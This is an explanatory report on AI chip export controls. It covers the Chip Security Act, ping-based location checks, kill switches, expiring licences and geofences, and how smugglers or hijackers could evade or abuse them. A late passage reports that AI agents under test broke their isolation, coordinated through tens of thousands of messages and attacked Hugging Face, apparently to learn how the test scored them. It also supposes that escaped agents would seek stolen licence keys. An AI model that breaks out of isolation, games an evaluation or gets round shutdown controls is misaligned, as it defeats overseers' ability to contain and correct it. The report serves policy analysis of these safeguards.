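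Its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. By November the Senate's version included the act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The House had passed its version without similar provisions, as Kasanmascheff noted in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026), so negotiators from the two chambers had to decide whether to include the act.

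Support grew that month after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned for 11 days over his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia, for suspected chip smuggling. The company says it complies with export law. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the act in the final defence bill. Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, that his was the last approval the negotiators needed and that the act had changed little. The negotiators expected to release the package within days, and both chambers still had to vote on it.

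### What the act would require

The most detailed recent wording is in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered for the House defence bill on 28 June. Within a year of the act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every exported AI chip meant for data centres. The mechanism must show reliably whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern, such as China. The text allows several kinds:

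- **Inspections:** periodic audits or inventories at the customer's approved site.
- **Company certifications:** periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for. They can come from a company with its headquarters in the United States, one of its subsidiaries, or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable. An American company must also show that it keeps secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.
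- **Ping-based checks:** software or firmware on the chip answers a trusted "landmark server", and the time it takes to answer limits how far away the chip can be.
- **Other mechanisms**, or combinations, that Commerce judges able to show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The act would let Commerce set different requirements for different regions and companies. Commerce could require a tag on every exported chip, which is how Senator Elizabeth Warren has summed up the act. It could also let an American cloud company simply certify its chips in Norway, while requiring a new reseller in Malaysia to run ping checks. Commerce could waive the requirements if they put American chipmakers at an undue disadvantage and other export powers had not solved the problem. The sponsors have loosened the wording since 2025, when Reuters reported that Foster's bill would give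 Commerce six months to write regulations requiring location technology.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version of the bill would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031, enough for ten more employees. The office also expected Commerce to deny more export licences.

### The kill-switch clause and "workload verification"

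Foreign buyers worry that a location tracker could become a kill switch. Huizenga's text addresses this by providing that nothing in the act "may be construed to direct the Secretary" of Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or a geofence, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. The same clause applies to mechanisms that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity and to location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

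The clause means only that the act does not order Commerce to require a kill switch. It is not a ban, and another line preserves whatever powers Commerce already has under export law. A buyer in the Gulf could rely on the clause as a statement about this act, but hardly as a promise about future American policy.

Some drafts also mentioned checks on what a chip is computing. The House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft from July 2025, mentions "workload verification methods" and methods of modifying illegally acquired chips. Huizenga's text of June 2026 contains neither phrase. The difference is important for anyone worried about hijacking, because a location check discloses where a machine is, while a workload check has to disclose something about the work itself, as a wiretap discloses a call.

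Workload checks could still return. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, noted that an early version of the bill postponed more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down or collecting data from them, until after a feasibility study. Huizenga's text keeps a similar study, which covers ways to prevent tampering and "any other method" that Commerce considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. Commerce could later require improved mechanisms based on that study.

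### How a ping check works

A landmark server is a computer whose location the checker knows. Suppose one is in Singapore, and a chip is licensed for use in a data centre in Malaysia.

1. The server picks a random number that it has never used before, sends it to the chip and notes the time.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key that its manufacturer built into it, and sends the signature back.
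3. The server notes the time again and checks the signature, which tells it which chip's key produced the answer.
4. The server converts the reply time into a maximum distance.

The random number stops anyone from preparing the answer in advance. The reply time works as a limit because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. In optical fibre, light covers about 200. If the reply arrives after 8 milliseconds, the signal had at most 4 milliseconds for each direction:

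4 ms × 300 km per ms = 1,200 km (speed of light)

4 ms × 200 km per ms = 800 km (through fibre)

If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply after 8 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,200 km of the server, and probably within 800, since most internet traffic runs through fibre. The chip can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

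Anything that slows the reply makes the chip look farther away than it is. Cables take detours, networks get busy, and the chip needs time to compute the signature. A smuggler can also add delay, but he can't make the signal arrive sooner, so he can't make a chip look nearer than it is. If the Malaysian chip answers after 30 milliseconds because of a congested line, the limit grows to 4,500 km, far enough to include Shenzhen. The check then can't rule out that the chip is in China, but it doesn't show that the chip is there. Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must lie within the limit of each.

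The method gives only a rough location, which protects the owner's privacy but makes the method less useful near borders. A chip that replies after 2 milliseconds could still be up to 300 km away, so a server in Hanoi could not tell whether the chip was in a data centre in northern Vietnam or in one across the Chinese border.

### Evading the checks

A smuggler's easiest response to a ping is to keep the chips offline, so the checker has to treat a missing answer as a warning. Under Huizenga's text, Commerce could require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of a country of concern, after a reasonable time to check or repair it. But legitimately held chips also can't answer while they are boxed. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that delay-based checks reveal little during shipping and storage, which is when Transformer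 reports that smuggling typically happens.

IAPS suggests combining methods, with pings as the first line of detection and video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong.

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Which chips were there on the day | Expensive, and little is known between visits |
| Video inspection | The same, at less cost | Easier to stage, for example with AI-generated video |
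| Company certification | The owner's word, backed by legal liability | Depends on the owner's honesty and record-keeping |
| Ping check | Roughly where a working chip is, at almost any time | Says little about chips that are offline |

A ping check also depends on the signing key staying inside the chip, because the server locates whichever machine signed the answer. If an owner could get the key out of the chip's protected area, a different machine could answer in the chip's place. CSIS noted that the draft it examined did not specify how to verify location in that case.

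The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, concedes that software or firmware checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware would be. It still expects them to deter smugglers, especially in large projects that would require falsifying the locations of many thousands of chips. That holds if each chip takes separate effort, but Blaze's method of evading escrow on the Clipper chip could be written into a program and copied. If somebody found a similar trick for location checks, falsifying the locations of thousands of chips would take little more effort than falsifying one.

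A location check doesn't reveal who is using a chip. Chinese companies also rent computing power in overseas data centres, whose chips may be where their licences allow. Congress and the Commerce Department are dealing with that through separate rules on remote access.

### Whether it can be done, and for how much

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "potentially infeasible". Foster recalls that Nvidia's representatives privately answered technical questions with the equivalent of "yes, of course we can do it" but never put anything in writing, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays the account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not comment on or confirm this, and Foster has a reason to tell the story because he sponsors the bill.

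The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", and prototypes have run on Nvidia's H100 chips. Reuters reported in 2025, citing two sources with direct knowledge, that Google already tracked its own AI chips for security purposes. Google controls its own data centres, though, and it is harder to track chips that belong to someone else who may be trying to hide them.

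The industry's stronger objection is that nobody has run ping checks on hundreds of thousands of chips in dozens of countries and counted the false alarms. Trade associations want the technology validated at global scale before the law requires it. The CAIS Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because a global test would need the deployment that the associations oppose. A smaller trial, for example in one region with many resellers, would partly resolve the problem, and Huizenga's text would let Commerce begin that way.

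Cost seems the weakest objection. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, concluded that ping checks were the cheapest of the options in the bill, according to Infobae. MIT Technology Review also considered them the hardest to evade. Guarding the ping results would be an additional cost.

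### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a product that does much of this, Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in December 2025 to let customers monitor their own chips. The customer installs an open-source program on its servers. The program reads data about the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, the service can also check cryptographically that a chip is genuine. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* adds that the software estimates location partly from network delays, the same principle as a ping check.

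Jacobs reported in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the agent can monitor a chip but cannot disable it or change its behaviour. Jacobs thought the agent would do little against smuggling because operators could decline to use it.

Nvidia has since made the tool harder to decline. It reportedly told computing providers in Southeast Asia that they must enrol to have official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November 2026, the week Huang was due to testify in Congress, it announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI to use the tool, so that the Commerce Department can audit which chips they have and where. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, but one of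 the largest AI data centres can hold more than that. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery, according to the same article.

Nvidia gave no date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalties for ignoring it. A company that plans to resell its chips and vanish would presumably avoid enrolling if it could, so the requirement's effectiveness depends on whether Nvidia refuses to supply companies that don't enroll.

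### The register as a target

Huizenga's text would allow Commerce to keep a record of exported chips, including each chip's location and current end-user. Commerce could demand the information it needs for this from anyone involved in designing, selling, distributing or physically securing the chips. IAPS also recommends a central registry to accompany delay-based checks.

Supporters can fairly say that a ping discloses only a coarse location and gives no access to the owner's data. But the register would probably hold street addresses and company names, taken from licences and inspections, for every covered chip that American companies had exported.

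A smuggler could use a stolen copy of the register much as a spy uses the list of wiretap targets, to learn which missing chips officials have noticed and which shipments they still believe are in place. If he could also change entries, he could mark diverted chips as present. A foreign intelligence service could use the register to learn about smaller installations and their users, such as a defence ministry that rents space under another company's name. The register would add little about the largest data centres, which are hard to hide because they occupy huge buildings and need as much electricity as a town.

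Nvidia's servers already hold location data for some of its chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software, whereas Jacobs writes that Nvidia can see where its chips appear. Both may be right if customers' data sits on Nvidia's service but the company has agreed to look at only some of it. Such an agreement would not stop an intruder who got into the servers from looking at the rest.

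Besides location, the agent records how heavily each chip is working, how much power it draws and how fast data move between chips. Someone watching these figures could probably tell when a company started training a large model and how long the training ran. Like a phone company's call records, the figures cover the timing and amount of activity but not its content.

A hijacked wiretap exposes people's conversations. The register is a less valuable target because it holds no conversations, customer files or AI models, but officials may guard it less well for the same reason. The Congressional Budget Office expected the ten new employees to write regulations, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports, but did not list guarding the register among their duties. Even the FBI, which has far more experience of protecting secrets, suffered a breach in 2026 of a network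 that reportedly held surveillance targets' phone numbers.

### False reports

An outsider might also want to make legitimate chips look smuggled. Added delay can only make a chip seem farther away, so smugglers can't use it to pass the check, but anyone who could slow the connection between a data centre and a landmark server could make the data centre's chips fail. A competitor might do this to a cloud provider that was waiting for its next export licence, or a foreign government might do it to damage relations between Washington and an ally.

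Under Huizenga's text, the damage would be limited. A failed check could lead to a report to BIS, but the owner would first get time to verify or repair the mechanism. An inspector could then visit and count the chips. The worst likely outcome is a delayed shipment, some embarrassment, and BIS spending its few inspectors on false alarms, which might help real smugglers.

The consequences would be more serious if a chip had to pass its location check to keep running. Foster has said he will propose expiring licences for advanced chips next year, and a false report under such a scheme might shut down a data centre.

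### A way into the servers

Tracking software could do the most harm to an honest customer by giving an intruder a way into the customer's servers. A program that runs on thousands of servers in many companies and gets its updates from one source is an attractive target, even for an intruder with no interest in location data. If he could alter the updates, he could install his own program on those servers, much as the KA-SAT intruders probably did with the modems.

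The Fleet Intelligence agent only reads data because Nvidia wrote it that way. A tampered version could do anything within the permissions the customer had given it. The design lowers this risk for customers who take precautions, since they install and manage the agent themselves, can inspect its public code, and can test updates before using them.

For a bare ping check, the chip only has to receive a number, sign it and return it. A small program can do that without permission to change anything else on the machine. The risk therefore depends more on how much software the authorities or the chipmaker add to the check than on the check itself.

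The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes the critics' case and cites Clipper as a warning. It attributes Clipper's failure to the dangers of deliberately weakening security, but Clipper's known flaws better fit the center's other objection, that smugglers could evade location checks because the methods are brittle and untested at scale. Both objections can hold, since a smuggler may get around the software while honest customers leave it running and bear whatever risk it brings.

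Supporters answer that the added risk is small, because AI chips already send their operators a stream of data about temperature and power. This is reasonable for customers who already use such monitoring, but less persuasive for a bank or ministry that deliberately keeps its machines off outside networks, since it would have to open a connection. Under the act, such a customer could accept inspections instead, if Commerce allowed it.

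## Remote disabling of AI chips

Unlike a location check, which can only report on a chip, a remote disable would stop the chip or slow it down. Whoever controlled the mechanism could do to a data centre roughly what the intruders did to Viasat's modems. The Chip Security Act doesn't order the Commerce Department to require such a mechanism, but researchers have worked out several ways to build one. Politicians use "kill switch" for a range of measures, most of which do nothing to the chips. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, acknowledged that the phrase "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to", according to The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*.

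### Switches outside the chip

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a CSET guide for policymakers, sorts ways of shutting down AI systems by level, from the hardware and buildings up to the software through which an AI system acts. Each level has an "intervention owner", who has the technical control to carry out a shutdown. An AI developer can close a user's account or stop running a model. A network operator can block one internet address or many. A data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Broader actions stop more unrelated work.

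These owners can already act without any change to the chip. A switch inside the chip moves control from the operator to somebody far away. This matters when the operator is unwilling to turn the machine off, for example a smuggler or a foreign data centre that rejects an American order.

The main federal bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would place shutdown controls with the developer. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The operator would have to be able to stop the model from answering, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. After a serious incident, such as a loss of control or an unintended act that kills ten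 people, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could order any of these steps. A company could ask DHS to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime or face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

The company, not DHS, would carry out a shutdown, so an outsider could abuse the system only by breaking into the company or fooling it with a forged order. The company must confirm to DHS that it has carried out an order, which would expose a forgery, though perhaps only after the shutdown. The bill doesn't specify how a company should check that an order is genuine. It was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends.

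California is also considering a kill switch for AI models. Newsom's executive order of 18 September did not itself require one, but gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Their report proposes letting state officials halt a model at once if they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans will lose control of it. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order. California has no such power today, and the recommendations need legislation, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain its own system.

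The federal government has already cut off access to AI models without any new mechanism. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new models from the AI company Anthropic.

### A disable command

The simplest switch in a chip is a signed order to stop.

1. The issuer, a government agency or the chipmaker, writes a message that names a chip by serial number. It adds a number that works only once and signs the message with its private key.
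2. The message travels to the chip over the internet and the data centre's own network.
3. The chip's firmware, the basic software that runs inside it, checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer installed.
4. If the check succeeds, the chip refuses further work or slows down until it receives a signed command to resume.

If hackers break into the issuer's systems, they can stop every chip within reach in minutes. They don't have to steal the key if they can access a system that signs whatever it receives. The chips keep running if the issuer stops sending commands or the owner cuts the connection.

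A smuggler would therefore cut the connection on the first day. The command would reach only chips left online, which would mostly belong to honest customers. A plain disable command would do little against smugglers, but a hijacker could use it to shut down honest customers' chips.

### An expiring licence

Designers have mostly preferred chips that stop unless they regularly receive permission to continue, rather than chips that stop on command. Two reports in January 2024 brought such ideas to policymakers in Washington. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, argued in *Secure, Governable Chips* that commercial chips, including some of the most advanced AI chips, already contained much of the necessary security technology. RAND, a research organisation, described a licensing scheme in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, along with a "fixed set", which lets a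 chip exchange data at full speed only with a fixed group of other chips, so that a buyer can't combine small purchases into a supercomputer.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) sets out a minimal version of licensing that a manufacturer could add to existing chips through a firmware update, perhaps within a year. The name for the approach is offline licensing, because the chip doesn't have to be on a network. It works roughly as follows:

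1. The chip identifies itself to the regulator.
2. The regulator decides whether the owner may continue, and signs a licence for that chip alone.
3. The owner loads the licence. Somebody can carry it into a data centre that has no internet connection.
4. The chip checks the signature, confirms that it hasn't used this licence before, and runs.
5. When the licence runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it receives another.

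The design depends on three security features. Firmware verification prevents the owner from installing firmware without the licence check. Rollback protection prevents the owner from reinstalling an older version that the manufacturer signed before the check existed. Secure memory that keeps its contents without power lets the chip keep a record of which licences it has used. A skilled attacker might still defeat these protections, but the 2024 design paper suggests that this could take expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

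A licence can run out by the calendar or by the amount of work done. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that unlock a set number of operations. This avoids the need for a clock that the owner can't tamper with. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need this much for 30 days at full speed:

10^15 × 86,400 seconds × 30 = 2.6 × 10^21 operations

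The same licence would last 60 days at half speed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using such budgets as a "pause button" on AI development, since governments could stop renewing them. The pause would be slow, because chips could keep running until they used up their remaining budgets.

Hackers who steal the licence-signing key can use it only to keep chips running that should stop, so its most eager buyers would be smugglers. To stop chips, hackers need enough control over the issuer's operations to withhold renewals. Chips would also stop if a fire or government shutdown prevented the issuer from sending renewals, or if the issuer deliberately cut off the owner, which is the purpose of the design.

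Some designs would move more of the decision into the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, proposes adding a separate "guarantee processor" that monitors how the owner uses the chip, inside an enclosure that protects against tampering. A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), considers both building this into new chips and retrofitting old ones. A chip could then enforce an agreed rule, such as a limit on the size of a training run, without needing a new licence each month, so it would not stop working if the issuer failed to send one. But the rules are meant to be updatable, so whoever can change them has a kill switch, and a hijacker would target the update process.

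Congress may take up licensing soon. Reuters reported in 2025 that Foster wanted to prevent chips without a proper export licence from starting up. The bill he plans for next year would require advanced chips to verify a licence before connecting. If chips checked only then, an outage at the issuer would block new or restarted machines but leave the rest running. If they had to repeat the check regularly, the plan would carry the risks of any expiring licence.

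### Thirty days without renewals

Suppose a cloud company runs 30,000 AI chips on 30-day licences, and the issuer stops renewing them. How fast the company loses the use of its chips depends on when it last renewed each licence. It might have renewed them all just before the issuer stopped. It might renew 1,000 a day, each just before it expires. Or it might spread renewals out but renew each licence with 15 days left, so that every chip always has between 15 and 30 days remaining.

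| Days since renewals stopped | Chips stopped: all renewed just before | Chips stopped: spread out, renewed at the last moment | Chips stopped: spread out, renewed 15 days early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 30 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |

By day 30 the company has lost everything in each case. The damage could start earlier than estimated, because chips training a large model work in step, and losing a thousand may interrupt all of them until engineers rearrange the job.

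A hijacker who has taken over the issuer and refuses renewals produces the same table, but the company will notice the first licence that fails to arrive. With early renewal, the company then has 15 days to telephone the issuer, and the issuer has 15 days to remove the hijacker. Once the issuer is working again, it can send new licences, which are short files, and the chips resume as soon as they receive them. Viasat, by contrast, was still replacing modems weeks after it was attacked.

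This protection disappears if a new licence can replace an old one. A hijacker with the signing key could then disable every chip by sending it a licence that expires in a minute. Designers could prevent this by letting new licences add permission but never remove it.

The slow decline also means that a government trying to stop a dangerous AI system would have to wait up to 30 days. Daily licences would let it stop the fleet within a day, but a one-day outage at the issuer would then stop the fleet too. The issuer would also have to sign 30,000 licences a day for this one customer instead of 1,000.

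### A geofence

To know whether it is inside its permitted area, a geofenced chip can't just read its position from satellites, because an owner could feed it false signals. It needs outside confirmation, and the ping check offers one way to get it:

1. A landmark server pings the chip and times the reply.
2. If the reply comes back fast enough, the server signs a dated statement that the chip is within the permitted distance.
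3. The chip checks the statement and keeps running until it lapses, say after a day.
4. Without a fresh statement, the chip stops or slows down.

This is in effect a very short licence that the issuer renews only if the chip is in the right place. If hackers obtain a landmark server's key, they can falsely certify the location of smuggled chips. If they can change the list of permitted areas, they can remove a whole country, and every chip there will stop working once its current statement expires. A server outage would also stop honest customers' chips within a day, unless other servers are in range.

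An attacker may not need to break in. If chips shut down when they fail a location check, slowing the connection to the landmark server would turn off the data centre. If the check only flagged failures, the same delay could get an honest customer reported.

| Design | Issuer hacked | Issuer silent | Chip cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable command | Hijacker can stop every connected chip within minutes | Chips keep running | Chip keeps running, so smugglers escape |
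| Expiring licence, 30 days | Hijacker can hold back renewals, or license smuggled chips | Chips stop over as long as 30 days | Chip stops when its licence runs out |
| Geofence, one-day statements | Hijacker can redraw the area, or vouch for smuggled chips | Chips stop within a day | Chip stops within a day |

### Nvidia's and China's objections

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia's technology for locating and remotely shutting down chips was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained such a function. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The complaint also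 served China's policy of moving buyers to domestic chips, so it is weak evidence about the H20. But it shows that a proposal in Congress can damage foreign trust in an American company before any law exists.

Nvidia published its post against kill switches within a week, arguing mainly that a switch would be a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The post lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the uses of its processors. This makes the danger look larger than it would be under the current proposals, which concern AI chips for data centres. Nvidia also calls a hardware switch a permanent flaw, which is a fair objection to circuits that nobody can change later. Firmware licensing is easier to correct, but if a manufacturer can remove the check with an update, anyone who wants it removed has a reason to target the manufacturer.

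Supporters of a kill switch point out that people already accept phones that they can lock or wipe remotely. Nvidia answers that these features are optional and that the user controls them. The difference matters because the owner of a stolen phone locks out a thief, whereas an export authority would lock out the person who has the chip, possibly its lawful owner. The phone comparison shows that remote locking can work on very large numbers of devices, but not that buyers will accept a lock somebody else controls. Nvidia compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, and customers of Texas Auto Center in Austin had bought cars much like that.

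Nvidia does sell another kind of kill switch. In September 2026 it presented Sentry, a hardware system that can isolate a misbehaving AI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) within milliseconds, according to *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina, 2026). Sentry targets the agent rather than the customer's chip. If the customer controls Sentry, it is consistent with Nvidia's position, which never opposed shutdown mechanisms in general.

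Nobody is publicly known to have remotely disabled a commercial AI chip after its sale. *'Kill switch'*, Sharma's November 2026 column in Business Standard, makes the narrower claim that there is no widely documented case in which Nvidia, AMD or Intel publicly acknowledged doing so over an export violation. A company that had done it quietly might never admit it, but its customer would have had a reason to complain, and no such complaint is publicly known. Sharma also warns that chipmakers can shut chips down through telemetry, the measurements a chip reports about itself, but his own explanation is more careful. Telemetry only supplies information, and a shutdown also requires a built-in mechanism that acts on it.

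### The keys that vendors already hold

The best reply to Nvidia's objection is that AI chips already have a single point of failure. A chip accepts any firmware signed with its manufacturer's key, so a thief who had that key could sign firmware that disables the chip. Customers already live with that risk, so the important question is how much a kill switch would add to it.

This framing is right, and it refutes the claim that chips without a kill switch are safe from remote sabotage. But it doesn't follow that the added risk of a kill switch is small, because an update key differs from a kill switch in several ways.

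The most important difference between a firmware update and a disable command is how each is delivered. A data centre's staff normally decide when to install new firmware, and can try it on a few machines first. Someone who steals the update key must still get the firmware onto the chips, for example by breaking into the customer's network or deceiving its staff. A disable command is built to take effect without the customer's cooperation.

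The thief must also write firmware that does the damage and still runs on the chip, which few people could do. A built-in kill switch would save him that work, as it would have for the KA-SAT intruders.

A manufacturer signs firmware a few times a year, so it can lock the key away between releases. An issuer of 30-day licences for a million chips would sign more than 33,000 licences every day and would have to keep a signing system running constantly, which is much harder to protect than a key in a safe. A government switch would also increase the number of people who could lose a key.

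Expiring licences add a risk that updates don't, because chips would stop working if the licence issuer went down for a month. If Nvidia's update servers went down for that long, customers would miss some corrections but their chips would run as before.

These differences suggest that the added risk depends heavily on the design. It would be smallest for a control that the customer installs like ordinary firmware and that a hijacker could use only by withholding permission over several weeks, and largest for a command that any connected chip obeys immediately. The argument that vendors already have the keys is decent support for the first design but poor support for the second.

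Whoever holds the update key can install or remove the licence check, and so can override the licence issuer. Protecting the licence key more carefully than the update key would therefore add little security.

Any added risk has to be weighed against what customers would get in return. The 2024 firmware paper suggests that chipmakers could sell licensed chips to buyers whom export rules would otherwise exclude. Those buyers might not be able to get chips without a switch.

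### Who might hijack a switch

A rival state has the skill to hijack these controls and two possible motives. It might want to stop American or allied data centres at the start of a conflict, as Russia stopped Viasat's modems on the morning it invaded Ukraine. A disable command would suit this purpose far better than thirty-day licences, because an attack through licences would become visible weeks before it had its full effect. A state that relies on smuggled chips might prefer to steal a licence-signing key and keep the theft secret, so that its own chips kept running.

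An insider at the license issuer would need less skill. In Austin, a dismissed employee needed only a colleague's password. Staff at a licensing office would approve and refuse renewals every day, so an unauthorized refusal by one of them would look much like a proper one. Strictly, this would be misuse rather than hijacking, unless the official were acting for an outsider.

Expiring licences would give an extortionist a deadline. He could encrypt the issuer's files and demand money, and customers would press the issuer to pay as the expiry date approached. In early 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ stole data from Nvidia and demanded, among other things, that it remove a limiter that made some of its graphics cards less useful for mining cryptocurrency. The group leaked two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign Windows software, and other criminals used them to disguise malware.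 These certificates could not sign firmware for the chips, but the theft shows that a leading chipmaker can lose signing keys, and that a restriction on chips can itself become a reason to attack the company that imposed it.

An AI agent might also try to hijack a kill switch. This is still speculation where chips are concerned, but in July 2026 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of the models' hacking ability. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages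 and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test scored them.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents tried to control any chips. They do show that AI agents can attack an outside company in large numbers, for reasons their developer did not intend. An agent trying to keep running, or to use more computing power, would have little reason to stop chips. It would seek licences, so it would benefit from the same stolen key as a smuggler. If governments mean to use chip licences to stop AI systems that have escaped control, the issuer's computers would have to withstand attacks by those systems.

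The incident also exposes a gap in the AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu and Moran introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The bill lets DHS act only on incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and only for systems a company offers to others. As Broadband Breakfast notes, the breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. DHS might therefore have had no power to order a shutdown.

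A switch in the chips would not have helped at first either, because nobody could have told officials which chips to stop. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Feldgoise and colleagues list the origin of an incident among the things officials may need to know before they order a shutdown.

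## Whether better safeguards would remove the risk

The danger of a kill switch depends heavily on its design, but even a good design may not remove it. Governments hoped that good design could make police access to encrypted messages safe. A group of cryptographers and security specialists, including Blaze, Bellovin and Schneier, examined and rejected that idea in 1997, and a larger group with many of the same members did so again in 2015. Both groups wrote about decryption keys, but much of their reasoning applies to any mechanism that works on a device without its owner's consent.

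### The argument of 1997 and 2015

After Clipper failed, the US government promoted "key recovery", in which private companies as well as agencies could hold copies of users' keys. In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1997) set aside whether the police should have such access and examined what officials wanted from it. An agency had to be able to get a key within two hours, day or night, without the owner finding out, and the scheme had to cover most encryption worldwide. They argued that the problem came from these requirements, so no choice of cipher or database would fix it.

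Part of the problem was the complexity of handling requests for keys. For every request, the staff of a recovery centre would have to confirm that the officer and the court order were genuine, and that the order covered this person and these dates. They would then have to find the key, send it securely and record what they had done. More than 17,000 American law-enforcement agencies could make such requests, and foreign agencies would want to as well. Staff would have little time to resolve any doubts about a request. If officers proved their identity with digital signatures, anyone who stole one officer's signing key could use it to request other people's keys.

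New features also bring programming mistakes, and interception features are harder than most to test because police use them in secret. Such mistakes can last a long time. In 2015 Abelson and colleagues pointed to security holes that researchers had recently found in the software that protects web traffic. The holes dated back to the weak encryption that American export rules had encouraged in the 1990s, which many websites still supported for customers with old software.

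A recovery centre is also a concentrated target. Without one, a thief who wants to read a thousand companies' messages has to break into a thousand companies. If one centre holds all their keys, he needs only one break-in and can put far more effort into it. The 2015 group had a recent example in the US Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel office. Many federal agencies had lost sensitive data because of its poor security.

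Finally, the centre has to keep its secrets for years and still have them ready within hours. It would have to be able to decrypt even if, during those years, it relaxed its security, went bankrupt or sold itself to a customer's competitor. A thief who steals an escrowed key can read old messages as well as new ones.

This last point is weaker for AI chips. Stealing a licence-signing key doesn't expose anything from the past, and Abelson and colleagues noted in 1997 that people who lose a signature key can revoke it and get a new one. An issuer of chip licences could do the same, but only if it could replace the matching public key in chips already sold.

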